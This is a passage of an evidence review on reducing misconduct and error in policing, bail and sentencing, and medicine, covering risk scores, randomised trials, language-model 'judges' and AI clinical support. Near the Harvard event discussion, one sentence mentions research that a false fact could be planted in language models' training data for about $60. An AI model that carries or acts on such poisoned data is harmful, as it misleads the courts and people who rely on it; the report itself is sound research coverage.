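The model learns from a police department's records, so it might predict who gets caught rather than who offends. Stoddard and colleagues give the example of an officer with "clout", whose friends suppress complaints. They tested for this using two changes in Chicago around 2017, when the city overhauled the agency that investigates complaints and finished giving officers body cameras. Investigators began to uphold many more complaints, while total complaints, use-of-force reports and police shootings fell. The most likely explanation is that the records improved, since there is no other sign that officers were behaving worse.

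The researchers trained one model on the older records and another on the newer ones, then compared the officers each would have flagged in 2017. Of the officers both models flagged, 27% later had a complaint upheld, compared with 2.9% of the whole force. The figure was 22.1% for officers flagged only by the model trained on newer records, and 6% for those flagged only by the model trained on older records. Because the older records were poor, the model trained on them missed a group of high-risk officers, but it still did better than chance.

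It's a clever test, but it can't detect misconduct missing from both sets of records, such as beatings in a district where nobody dares to complain.

The best warning sign was a long series of complaints, including minor and unproven ones. When the researchers gave the model only upheld complaints, it lost nearly half its predictive power. Yet at least 87 of 178 police union contracts in a study they cite limit how departments can use old disciplinary records, and some require destroying them after as little as six months. Keeping unproven complaints may be unfair to falsely accused officers, but destroying them removes information that any warning system needs, with or without AI.

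Since the number of complaints matters so much, a department could rank officers by their complaints from the past two years. This ranking identifies about a quarter fewer of the officers who later offend than the model does. But it suits small departments, which have too few records to train a good model. Departments with fewer than 500 officers account for about 60% of police killings in the United States.

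When Stoddard and colleagues adjusted the scores for arrests, stops and assignments, 70% of the flagged officers stayed on the list and the predictions got slightly worse. These results count against officers' frequent objection that complaints only show who is working hardest. The on-duty model flagged white, Black and Hispanic officers at about the same rate.

### Who should get the training?

Stoddard and colleagues suppose that flagged officers take a course that reduces misconduct by 20%, a figure from the Sit-D trial. This lets us compare the prediction model with training alone in the same city. The table assumes one round of training for either all 12,640 officers or 5% of them. It counts officers with an upheld on-duty complaint in the following two years. Without training, there would be about 240.

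| Who takes the course | Officers trained | Misconduct prevented | Offending officers prevented | Cost of the course | Cost of choosing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 12,640 | 20% | 48 | $10–11 million | None |
| Top 5% by the model | 632 | 4.4% | 11 | $0.5 million | Up to $5 million |
| Top 5% by complaints | 632 | 3.3% | 8 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Random 5% | 632 | 1% | 2 | $0.5 million | None |

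Each percentage is the group's share of the offenders multiplied by 20%. The group chosen by the model contains 22% of the offenders, so the course prevents 4.4% of the total. Ranking officers by complaints finds a quarter fewer offenders, or 16.5%, so the course prevents 3.3%. Stoddard and colleagues estimated the costs of choosing each group, and they think a model would cost at most $5 million to build.

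Choosing officers with the model prevents more than four times as much misconduct per officer trained as choosing them at random, so it is a good way to fill a course with few places. But training everyone prevents far more misconduct than any form of targeting, because targeting misses most future offenders.

The model also has to do better than ranking officers by number of complaints. It prevents misconduct by two or three more officers than that ranking does, but may cost $4.5 million more to build. The city could instead use the ranking and spend the $4.5 million on training over 5,000 other officers chosen at random. The ranking and the extra training together would prevent about 10% of misconduct, more than twice as much as the model. A model lasts longer than one training course, but at that price the city would have to reuse it for about seven rounds to match the alternative. If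 it cost only $2 million, three rounds would be enough. Several similar cities could bring the price down that far by sharing one model, although nobody knows yet how well such a model works across cities.

If the savings from fewer injuries are real, each place on the course saves more than it costs, so there is little reason to ration places. The main obstacle would be time, since sixteen hours for every officer adds up to about 200,000 hours away from other duties.

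These results depend on generous assumptions, and the 20% is the shakiest. Dube and colleagues measured force, most of which is lawful, and the calculation assumes that misconduct falls with it. That may be wrong, since Owens and colleagues found fewer arrests but no detectable change in complaints. The table also assumes that the effect lasts two years, but the trial established it for only four months. If officers needed the full course every four months, training everyone would cost over $30 million a year, and the targeted options would become more attractive to a city that couldn't afford that.

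High-risk officers may also respond differently from their colleagues. If the course worked twice as well on them, the group the model selected would account for an 8.8% reduction, and the group selected by complaint ranking would account for 6.6%. If the course had no effect on them, training either group would prevent nothing. A department could measure the effect by assigning flagged officers to the course by lottery.

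A course in careful judgement would probably have done little to change the behaviour of the Oakland officers accused of planting drugs and writing false reports. No jury convicted any of them. According to Hetey and colleagues, their tactics were an open secret in the department, and other officers respected the accused. A count of complaints might have flagged them if the department had recorded the complaints honestly. Instead, an officer who had worked nine shifts exposed them.

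## Have rules, risk scores or AI judges made bail and sentencing fairer?

Judges can treat two people with much the same case very differently. This failing is easier to measure than police brutality because judges rule in public and leave a record. In 1974 Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge gave 50 federal judges in and around New York the same 20 files and asked them to choose sentences. In an extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison with no fine to 20 years and a $65,000 fine.

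Real cases are never identical, so later researchers have mostly compared judges who are randomly assigned cases. In the study by Manchanda and colleagues, two Houston magistrates agreed on only about 55% of similar bail cases, which is fairly typical. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research on judges and risk scores, cites even wider gaps between judges in asylum cases.

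Some of this variation is noise, but some reflects a disagreement about values. Every bail judge has to weigh jailing people who would have behaved against freeing people who will misbehave. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that strict and lenient judges may differ in which mistake they mind more. Better predictions won't settle that disagreement, but a rule or a program with a fixed cut-off can, by imposing one answer on every judge.

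The most famous evidence that judges are erratic is also among the weakest. Shai Danziger and colleagues (2011) studied 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on parole. The share of requests granted fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero before each meal break, then returned to about 65% afterward. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of cases wasn't random, because prisoners without lawyers, who tend to lose, usually went last. Andreas Glöckner then showed by simulation that judges would produce a similar drop if they avoided starting long cases just before lunch, since granting a request takes longer than refusing one. Hunger may still matter a little, but this study doesn't justify replacing a parole board, and a court worried about the effect could randomize the order of its hearings for free.

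### Sentencing by table

Congress tried to use rules to stop sentences from depending on which judge heard the case. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, which took effect in 1987, a judge places the crime on a scale of 43 levels and the offender's record in one of six categories. A table then gives the sentencing range, which is 33 to 41 months for a first offender at level 20, for example. Until 2005 the judge had to stay within the range unless the case was unusual.

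James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith (1999) found in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* that the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months, before the guidelines and about 11%, or 3.9 months, afterwards. A one-month reduction is a real improvement, but a modest one for such an elaborate system. The percentage gap fell proportionally more than the gap in months because sentences had grown longer.

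In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because they let judges raise sentences based on facts that no jury had found. The Court therefore made the guidelines advisory. Crystal Yang (2014) studied nearly 400,000 defendants and found that the differences between judges doubled after the ruling. Judges appointed after *Booker*, who had never been bound by the guidelines, departed from them more than longer-serving judges. Each study compares one period with another, so other changes could explain either result. Together they are more convincing, because disparity fell after the guidelines took effect and rose after they became advisory.

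Federal sentences became longer as they became more consistent. The US Sentencing Commission estimated in its own 2004 review that offenders were serving almost twice as long as in 1984, partly because Congress had also passed mandatory minimum sentences. One of those laws set the same five-year minimum for 5 grams of crack cocaine as for 500 grams of powder. Most people convicted of crack offenses were Black, so judges who applied the law uniformly still produced a large racial disparity, which Congress reduced only in 2010.

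The table also gave prosecutors more power. If the charge largely determines the sentence, so does the prosecutor who chooses it, and prosecutors make that choice in private. Marit Rehavi and Sonja Starr (2014) found that Black men received federal sentences about 10% longer than comparable white men, and that prosecutors' initial choice of charges explained at least half of the gap. Yang found that prosecutors' use of charges with mandatory minimums depended on which judge had the case. A program that calculated sentences from the charge sheet would have the same weakness.

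### Taking money out of bail

When a judge sets bail at $500, defendants who can't raise the money stay in jail while others go free. New Jersey almost stopped using cash bail in January 2017. Between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018, the number of people in its jails awaiting trial fell by 44%. The state's courts compared defendants from 2014 with defendants from 2017 and found that the share of court dates they kept fell from 92.7% to 89.4%, while the share charged with a new serious crime rose from 12.7% to 13.7%. Those changes are small compared with the fall in jailing, and a 2024 study by Jaclyn Jahn and colleagues found no rise in gun violence. But the racial disparity remained, since far fewer Black people were in jail in 2018 than in 2012 but they made up 54% of the jail population in both years.

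New Jersey also introduced a risk score, detention hearings, and trial deadlines. Its results therefore reflect the combined changes, and supporters of risk scores and of bail reform can both cite them as evidence.

Illinois abolished cash bail in September 2023. Researchers at Loyola University Chicago reported that in the first year courts issued warrants for missed hearings in about 15% of cases, down from 17%. Crime was falling across the United States at the time, so any before-and-after comparison favors the law. The law also lets a judge jail someone before trial only if a prosecutor asks, so here too the prosecutor has gained influence over the result.

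Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, ended cash bail for most misdemeanours, which are minor crimes. According to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Ending Cash Bail for Most Misdemeanors Is Associated with Improved Public Safety*, more than 85% of people arrested for misdemeanours in 2015 had a cash bond, and more than 60% stayed in jail until their case ended. Those figures are now about 14% and 10%. Convictions also fell, and more cases ended in acquittal or dismissal. One likely reason is that fewer people were held in jail, where a person may plead guilty just to go home, though the centre's figures can't separate that effect from other changes in the county.

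These reforms changed what judges were allowed to do. Most courts that adopted risk scores left the judges' powers alone.

### Advice that wore off

Kentucky has required judges to consider a risk score since 2011, and Megan Stevenson studied the effects using more than a million criminal cases. The Intercept (2020) reports from her study that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the requirement began, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Her abstract, reprinted in the American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017), reports that total releases rose only slightly, perhaps because many of those spared bail would have posted it anyway. Missed court dates and crime before trial both increased.

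*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes research showing that Kentucky judges ignored a tool's recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. As a result, the tool, which was meant to make bail fairer, widened the racial gap.

Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received a recommendation in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. Albright suggests that the recommendation protects the judge from blame, which would give her a reason to follow it even if she believes she knows better. If she frees someone who then commits a crime, she can point out that the official tool advised it. She doesn't need that protection when she jails a harmless person, because nobody finds out that he was harmless.

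This account treats risk scores partly as a way to correct judges' incentives, but there are other ways to do that. Kentucky elects its judges. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* blames electoral pressure for judges' neglect of the scores and argues for changing how states choose and retain judges. That would be slow and hard to test, but it would address the same fear of blame and would not depend on how well anyone can predict crime.

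Virginia introduced a risk score in 2003 to help judges keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raised the score, and *Ghosting the Machine* reports that young offenders would have received longer sentences if judges had followed it. Many judges consider youth a reason for leniency, so they departed from the score. Jennifer Doleac and Stevenson estimated that following the score in every case would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment overall, but slightly increased reoffending. In practice, they found no detectable reduction in imprisonment or improvement in public safety, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the score's influence shrank over time.

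A judge who spares a 19-year-old may think prison too harsh for him without being mistaken about his risk. But Virginia's judges also departed from the score in ways that led to longer sentences for Black offenders, which is much harder to defend.

### The Dane County trial

Kentucky and Virginia introduced their scores without a proper comparison group, but Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner, who holds the first hearing after an arrest, saw a score called the Public Safety Assessment in randomly chosen cases. It uses a person's age, current charge and criminal record to rate the risk of missing court and the risk of new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also includes a warning flag for violence. A second step combines these ratings with local policy to recommend either cash bail or a "signature bond", which is release on a signed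 promise to return.

PBS Wisconsin described one of these hearings, in which the defendant had three misdemeanour cases pending, including one for allegedly punching his fiancée, and had already missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash. The commissioner said, "I think it's a close call," but followed the score and released him without payment.

The score influenced decisions. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that, among people rated 5 for new crime, commissioners gave a signature bond to 45% when they saw the score and 58% when they did not. But the share of people accused of a new crime was similar, at 28% in cases with a score and 27% in cases without one. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly either, so the trial found no significant harm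 and none of the improvements the score's supporters had hoped for.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. The score may be a poor guide to risk, since people with high and low ratings missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail itself may also have little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of the people arrested would behave well under one bail decision and badly under the other. If that is right, even a perfect forecast could change the behaviour of only about 50 people in 1,000 cases, and bail decisions would hardly affect public safety, though they would still matter to the people in jail.

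In an interim analysis of 1,891 cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, the score's advice was stricter than the judge's decisions. In hearings where the judge did not see the score, the judge imposed cash bail in 25% of cases, while the score would have recommended it in about 36%. This helps explain why the score on its own did worse than the judge, mainly by recommending cash bail for people who would have behaved without it. A strict cut-off produces more of those mistakes even if the score ranks people as well as a judge does. The comparison therefore tests the county's chosen cut-off, which it could have changed without changing the software, as much as it tests the score.

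The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it to choose. It too was harsher than the judge. We can infer little from this about the far stronger models of 2026, and Llama 3 was given only 12 facts about each person and nothing from the hearing.

In the study's analysis, the best way to combine the score with the judge's own assessment was to show the score only in extreme cases, where all the risk ratings were high. Even that would have reduced wrong decisions by only about one per hundred cases.

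Dane County started giving commissioners the score in every eligible case in January 2020, four years before the final report came out. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced the change in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*.

### When judges overrule the score

Judges who override a risk score may be adding knowledge the score lacks or restoring errors it was meant to remove. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) separated these two effects in a large city on the US East Coast.

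The study compared each judge with the algorithm set to release the same share of defendants, so being strict or lenient didn't count for or against her. It used the random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how the people she jailed would have behaved if released.

On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by overriding it at random. The remaining 10% of judges were both fairer and more accurate than the algorithm.

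The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. The weaker judges put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

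These findings support both remedies. The city could automate release and reduce misconduct on average, but it would lose the contribution of its best judges. It could let only those judges overrule the algorithm, once it had enough cases to identify them. Or it could train the other judges to consider the same things, as Angelova and colleagues suggest. The better judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, which might help in selecting new ones. The evidence for this last point is thin, because the study covered 62 judges and the best 10% were about six people.

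### What the simulation left out

In the New York simulation, where judges always followed the program, missed court dates fell by up to a quarter without any extra jailing. Courts that actually use risk scores have not seen improvements anywhere near that large. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 22 studies that found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of those studies were at serious risk of bias.

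Much of the gap comes from judges' freedom to reject the advice. In Dane County, the judge's decisions differed from the score's recommendations in about 30% of cases when he hadn't seen the score, and in about 24.5% when he had. Showing him the score reduced the disagreement by less than a fifth, so even if the score had been right every time, it would have delivered less than a fifth of its possible benefit. If judges reject lenient advice more often for defendants of one race, as in Kentucky, the result can be worse than no advice.

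Overrides can't be the whole explanation, because in Dane County the score would have done worse than the judge even if nobody had overruled it. The scores that courts use are mostly points systems that are older and simpler than the New York program. One way to grade a score is to measure how often it rates a person who went on to offend or miss court as riskier than a person who did not. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time, and six common pretrial scores were right between 64% and 73% of the time. A better score might help more, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed evidence that machine learning beats the old methods at this task, which involves only a few facts about each person.

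The New York study suggests that consistency has some value of its own. The researchers also trained a program to imitate the judges' decisions, with no data on who later missed court, and it still did better than the judges. Presumably it applied their general policy more consistently than they did.

Making the advice binding would recover some of the lost gain, but American law is an obstacle. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) discusses two state supreme court rulings, *Malenchik* in Indiana and *Loomis* in Wisconsin, that allowed risk scores at sentencing on the condition that judges remain free to decide how much weight to give them. This discretion limits the scores' effect. Most places that use risk scores for bail also leave judges this discretion, according to *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention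 Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024).

### A language model hears two cases

Risk scores only predict behaviour. A language model can read the briefs, apply the law and write an opinion, so it could in principle replace the judge. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran tested this by giving models the same files that other researchers had given to real judges.

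In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran an appeal 100 times through GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The same case had already gone to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. In it, a military chief appealed his conviction for helping an army commit war crimes. The case file had four versions, which varied two details: whether the defendant was remorseful and active in postwar reconciliation or mocked the tribunal, and whether an earlier ruling by the same court supported his conviction or undercut it. Only the earlier ruling should have mattered legally.

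GPT-4o followed the earlier ruling and ignored the defendant's character, much as the students had done. The judges tended to respond to the defendant's character and mostly disregarded the ruling. When the law supported conviction but the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while only 40% of the judges did. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Three of the 31 judges also reached decisions that contradicted their explanations, which the model never did.

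Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They told it that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. Its response mentioned the defendant's good works but did not base the decision on them.

War crimes are rare, so the second experiment, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used a car crash. A passenger had suffered $750,000 in damages for pain and disfigurement. She could recover all of it under Nebraska law, but only $250,000 under Kansas law. The judge only had to decide which state's law applied. In some versions the case was in a Wyoming court, which follows the simple rule of applying the law of the place where the crash happened. In others it was in a South Dakota court, which uses a vaguer standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. *Silicon Formalism*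 interprets that as the state where both people lived.

Sixty-one federal judges got the legally correct answer 52% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got it in all 200 runs. Among older or smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, GPT-4o 90% and GPT-4.1 50%. Sympathy had no significant effect on either the judges or the models.

The judges' decisions were less random than their 52% score suggests. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer, since its sources let a court weigh several other connections. Under Wyoming's clear rule, the judges were right about 77% of the time, averaged over its four versions. Most of their departures from that rule avoided its cap on damages. When the rule required them to cut a sympathetic victim's damages to $250,000, only a third did so. They also had just 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult.

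Still, 77% under a simple rule is poor, and the newest models made no mistakes. On the narrow skill of finding the applicable law in a well-prepared file, the evidence favours AI. Neither experiment tested setting bail, choosing a sentence, deciding which witness was lying, or noticing that a lawyer had left something out. The 200 runs of GPT-5 also tested one model, not 200 independent judges, so any blind spot would appear in every courtroom that used it.

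Earlier models were less consistent. Posner and Saran cite research by Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme in which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 decided invented disputes. Some models changed their answer to the same question in up to half of the cases, even on the setting meant to make them most predictable. GPT-5's perfect run suggests that models are becoming more consistent, at least on questions with a clear answer.

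### What courts allow in 2026

No American court lets a language model sentence defendants. The closest thing to an AI judge is in private arbitration, where the parties agree to accept the decision of someone other than a court. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely on paper. The AI drafts the decision, and a human arbitrator reviews it and can change it before it takes effect, so in practice the system is a very capable decision aid. Both sides must also agree to use it, which a person under arrest cannot freely do.

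Something similar is starting in the courts. Akdemir, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Judicial Simulation*, describe "simulated judgments", in which a language model helps draft the opinion while the judge keeps control and takes responsibility. It isn't clear whether the judge really keeps control. So far, the problem with risk scores has been that judges ignore them. But a judge can dismiss a score in a second, and will be much more tempted to sign a finished, well-argued opinion, particularly with 40 other cases waiting. The override rates for risk scores in Kentucky or Dane County are therefore a poor guide to how judges will treat drafted opinions.

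The European Union's AI Act classes software that helps judges apply the law as high-risk, and its preamble states that a human must make the final decision. China's Supreme People's Court took the same position in 2022. Panelists at a Harvard Law School event agreed that judges should not hand their decisions over to an AI model. One speaker mentioned research suggesting that someone could plant a false fact in such models' training data for as little as $60.

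Posner thinks AI is unlikely to replace judges soon, partly for political reasons, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Americans fight over who becomes a judge because they disagree about what judges should do, and he and Saran doubt that voters would accept a machine they couldn't influence in this way.

### Consistent and wrong

GPT-4.1 scored 50% in the car-crash experiment because it always chose the state where the two people lived, whatever the local rule was. This made it right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case. It would have scored perfectly on a test that measured only whether it treated like cases alike.

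Since the late 2010s, some Chinese courts have used software built around that kind of measurement. It compares a judge's draft sentence with sentences in similar past cases and, if the draft falls far outside the usual range, alerts the judge and in some courts a superior too. This form of AI monitoring is one of the few tools in this field that might catch misconduct as well as error, since a bribed judge's sentence may be unusually light. But a merciful judge's sentence can be just as light, so the alert is only as useful as the investigation that follows. If the investigator is a court president who wants to avoid trouble, judges will learn to stay near the average. A careful corrupt judge will also learn to avoid alerts by selling only sentences at the low end of the usual range.

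The average may be unjust. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai analysed the records behind the COMPAS risk score and concluded that models of this type increase the racial bias already in the data. The crack cocaine sentences were consistent for more than two decades. In the car-crash experiment, a judge who strictly followed the law would have cut a disfigured woman's damages by $500,000 because of a cap that the human judges tried hard to avoid. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down that cap in 2019, about a year later.

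This doesn't mean judges should disobey any law they dislike. The cap was valid when they decided, and a defendant is entitled to know the rules before he comes to court. Judges' departures also don't reliably make outcomes more just. In Kentucky and Virginia they favoured white defendants, and in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, most overrides achieved nothing. The case for discretion is strongest where judges must give written reasons and someone checks whether decisions made for those kinds of reasons turn out well. Few courts do this for overrides today, with or without AI.

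Someone also has to decide when a rule for sentencing or damages has gone wrong and argue for changing it. A model could probably draft that argument. Posner and Saran warn that an AI judge that always follows the formal law could even endanger the rule of law, if the public's acceptance of law depends on judges who sometimes soften it. Nobody has tested that. It would be easier to test whether people accept a machine's decision in small cases where the rules are clear and mercy matters less. The legal writer David Lat suggests starting with such cases, and in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* he offers to let a "judge-bot" rule on his own traffic ticket. A court could assign volunteers by lottery to the AI, a judge working as usual, or a judge with a fixed table of penalties, then compare the errors, appeals and cost.

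## What has reduced medical error and malpractice: procedure, incentives or AI?

Researchers have tested procedural reform and AI on far more people in medicine than in policing or the courts. Doctors also learn how their cases turned out more often than bail judges do, since a tumour that a radiologist misses will often cause symptoms within a few years. Most of the medical evidence is about error, such as a surgical team forgetting an antibiotic, rather than misconduct, such as billing for treatment that never took place.

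### One checklist, two results

In 2007 and 2008, eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania, tried a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization. The surgical team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm who the patient is and where to operate, check that any antibiotic was given within the past hour, count the sponges, and introduce themselves by name. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) report in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* that deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%.

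One of the eight hospitals was in Toronto, and the government of Ontario soon required every hospital in the province to publish how often its surgeons used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but both changes could easily be due to chance.

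The most likely explanation is that the two groups of hospitals used the same checklist differently. In the eight-hospital study, each site had a local leader and management support. The researchers told each leader where the hospital's practice fell short, and visited to help with training. Even so, staff completed all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked for only 57% of patients, up from 34%. Ontario's hospitals reported their own checklist use, which they put at 98% of operations or more, and the province did not require team training. A nurse can tick every box without the surgeon taking part. The Hospitalist covered an editorial on the Ontario study by Lucian Leape, a Harvard specialist in patient safety, under the heading *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*.

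Ontario also had less room to improve. Its death rate started at half that of the eight hospitals, partly because most of its operations were day cases. At the four sites in richer countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could also have been due to chance. Ontario's figures don't rule out a useful benefit, since they are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. A 20% fall would have meant about 150 fewer deaths every three months.

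Urbach and colleagues suggest that the first study may have exaggerated the benefit, since it had no comparison hospitals and the staff knew that researchers were watching. People who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada wrote in a reply, published by the Canadian health-care publisher Longwoods, that they were "troubled by the methodology and conclusions". They had a stake in the checklist's success, but some later evidence supports them. In a Norwegian trial by Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015), surgical departments in two hospitals began using the checklist at randomly assigned times, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. In Scotland, surgical deaths fell by 36.6% after a national programme that included the checklist, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, while patients who had no surgery showed no such improvement.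 The title of a review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, fairly summarises the evidence.

Following the recommended steps of care is probably necessary, but it may not be enough, for example when a baby needs a surgeon and the clinic doesn't have one. Katherine Semrau and colleagues (2017) tested a childbirth checklist in a randomised trial covering more than 150,000 births in Uttar Pradesh, India. Birth attendants who received regular visits from coaches followed the recommended steps much more often than those in the comparison clinics, but rates of death and serious complications hardly differed.

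### Who can stop the doctor?

A central line is a tube that runs into a large vein, and bacteria can travel along it into the blood. Starting in 2004, Peter Pronovost and colleagues had about 100 intensive care units in Michigan follow five steps, such as cleaning the skin with a particular disinfectant and removing lines that patients no longer needed. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* reports that these infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of central line use within 18 months.

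Doctors already knew the five steps. The Michigan programme let nurses stop a doctor who skipped one, and regularly showed each unit its own infection rate. But it had no comparison group, so some of Michigan's improvement may have happened without the programme. When England copied the programme, infections in its intensive care units fell by about 60%, but Julian Bion and colleagues (2013) found that they had already been falling and did not fall any faster after the training.

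I-PASS addresses a different weak point, the handoff of patients from one doctor to the next at the end of a shift. The name stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and "synthesis by receiver", in which the incoming doctor repeats the plan back. Amy Starmer and colleagues (2014) introduced it in nine children's hospitals with workshops, observation and feedback. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable injuries by 30%, while unpreventable injuries stayed about the same. This suggests that the decline didn't come from a general improvement in the patients' health, which would probably have lowered both kinds of injury. The fall in errors was statistically significant at six of the nine hospitals.

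Shortening shifts so that doctors are less tired reduced serious errors in a 2004 trial, but later trials were less encouraging. In the 2004 trial, at a Boston hospital, Christopher Landrigan and colleagues found that first-year trainees in intensive care made 36% more serious errors when they worked shifts of 24 hours or more. Karl Bilimoria and colleagues (2016) randomly allowed some of 117 American surgical training programmes to ignore the limits on shift length, while keeping the weekly limit of 80 hours. Death or serious complications followed 9.1% of operations in these programmes and 9.0% in those that kept the shift limits.

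Landrigan's group then tested shorter shifts in six children's intensive care units and found in 2020 that trainees on the shorter schedule made serious errors more often. The hospitals had cut hours without hiring enough people to cover them, so each trainee looked after an average of 8.8 patients instead of 6.7. The increase disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the number of patients. Shortening shifts without hiring anyone is a different reform from the one tested in the 2004 trial, even if the written rule is the same.

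### One radiologist and a program

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram taken to screen for breast cancer, as a procedural safeguard. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this system or one using AI. In the AI group, a program rated the risk of each scan, sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas. The AI therefore replaced the second reader for low-risk scans and advised the remaining radiologists. This cut the number of readings by 44%, which implies that nearly nine in ten scans had a single reader.

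Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the group screened without AI. False alarm rates were similar, at 1.5% and 1.4%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). Cancers found in the two years between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be chance, since the data fit anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial's main purpose was to show that AI was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it did.

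The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% needs some care. Each percentage is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the cancers that appeared within two years:

AI group: 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%

Two radiologists: 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than screening without it, but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. The two groups should have had about the same number of tumours at the start, so most of the extra ones would probably have come to light after the two years, or never. Finding some of them early may save lives. Others may grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and treating those does harm. If AI had found the same 338 cancers and prevented none of the later ones, its sensitivity would still have been 78%. The AI group also had fewer invasive and aggressive cancers between screenings, which is a better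 sign, but the numbers are small.

This trial is the closest medicine has to a direct comparison of AI with a procedure, and AI did at least as well with far less work. Gommers told ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI", since a radiologist still read every scan. Even so, a hospital that adopts the system needs fewer hours from radiologists. The trial used one AI product and fairly experienced readers. It also didn't record race or ethnicity, which is a real gap because the American health-care software discussed earlier made serious errors about Black patients.

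### A second opinion in Nairobi

Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, recently heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," she told Michigan Public (2026), crediting software called AI Consult. Clinical officers have three years of medical training and a year's internship, and they provide most primary care in Kenya. AI Consult checks their notes as they type, but they still make every decision. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice they can open or ignore, and red for a warning they must acknowledge before going on.

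Penda Health, which runs the clinics, gave the AI tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinical officers in early 2025. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that those with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model powered the tool, paid for the study and helped with the analysis. The independent doctors who judged the errors didn't know which visits had used AI, but they saw only the written notes. Their agreement with each other was near the bottom of the range usually labelled "fair", so individual judgements were unreliable, though the averages may still be informative.

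As with the surgical checklist, the results depended on how the tool was introduced. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which could have been chance, and officers who saw the red warnings left nearly as many unresolved as colleagues who never saw them. Penda then appointed enthusiasts in each clinic to coach the others, and showed officers how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%, and treatment errors fell by 13%. The 13% drop reflects both the AI and the management changes, and the study can't separate their effects.

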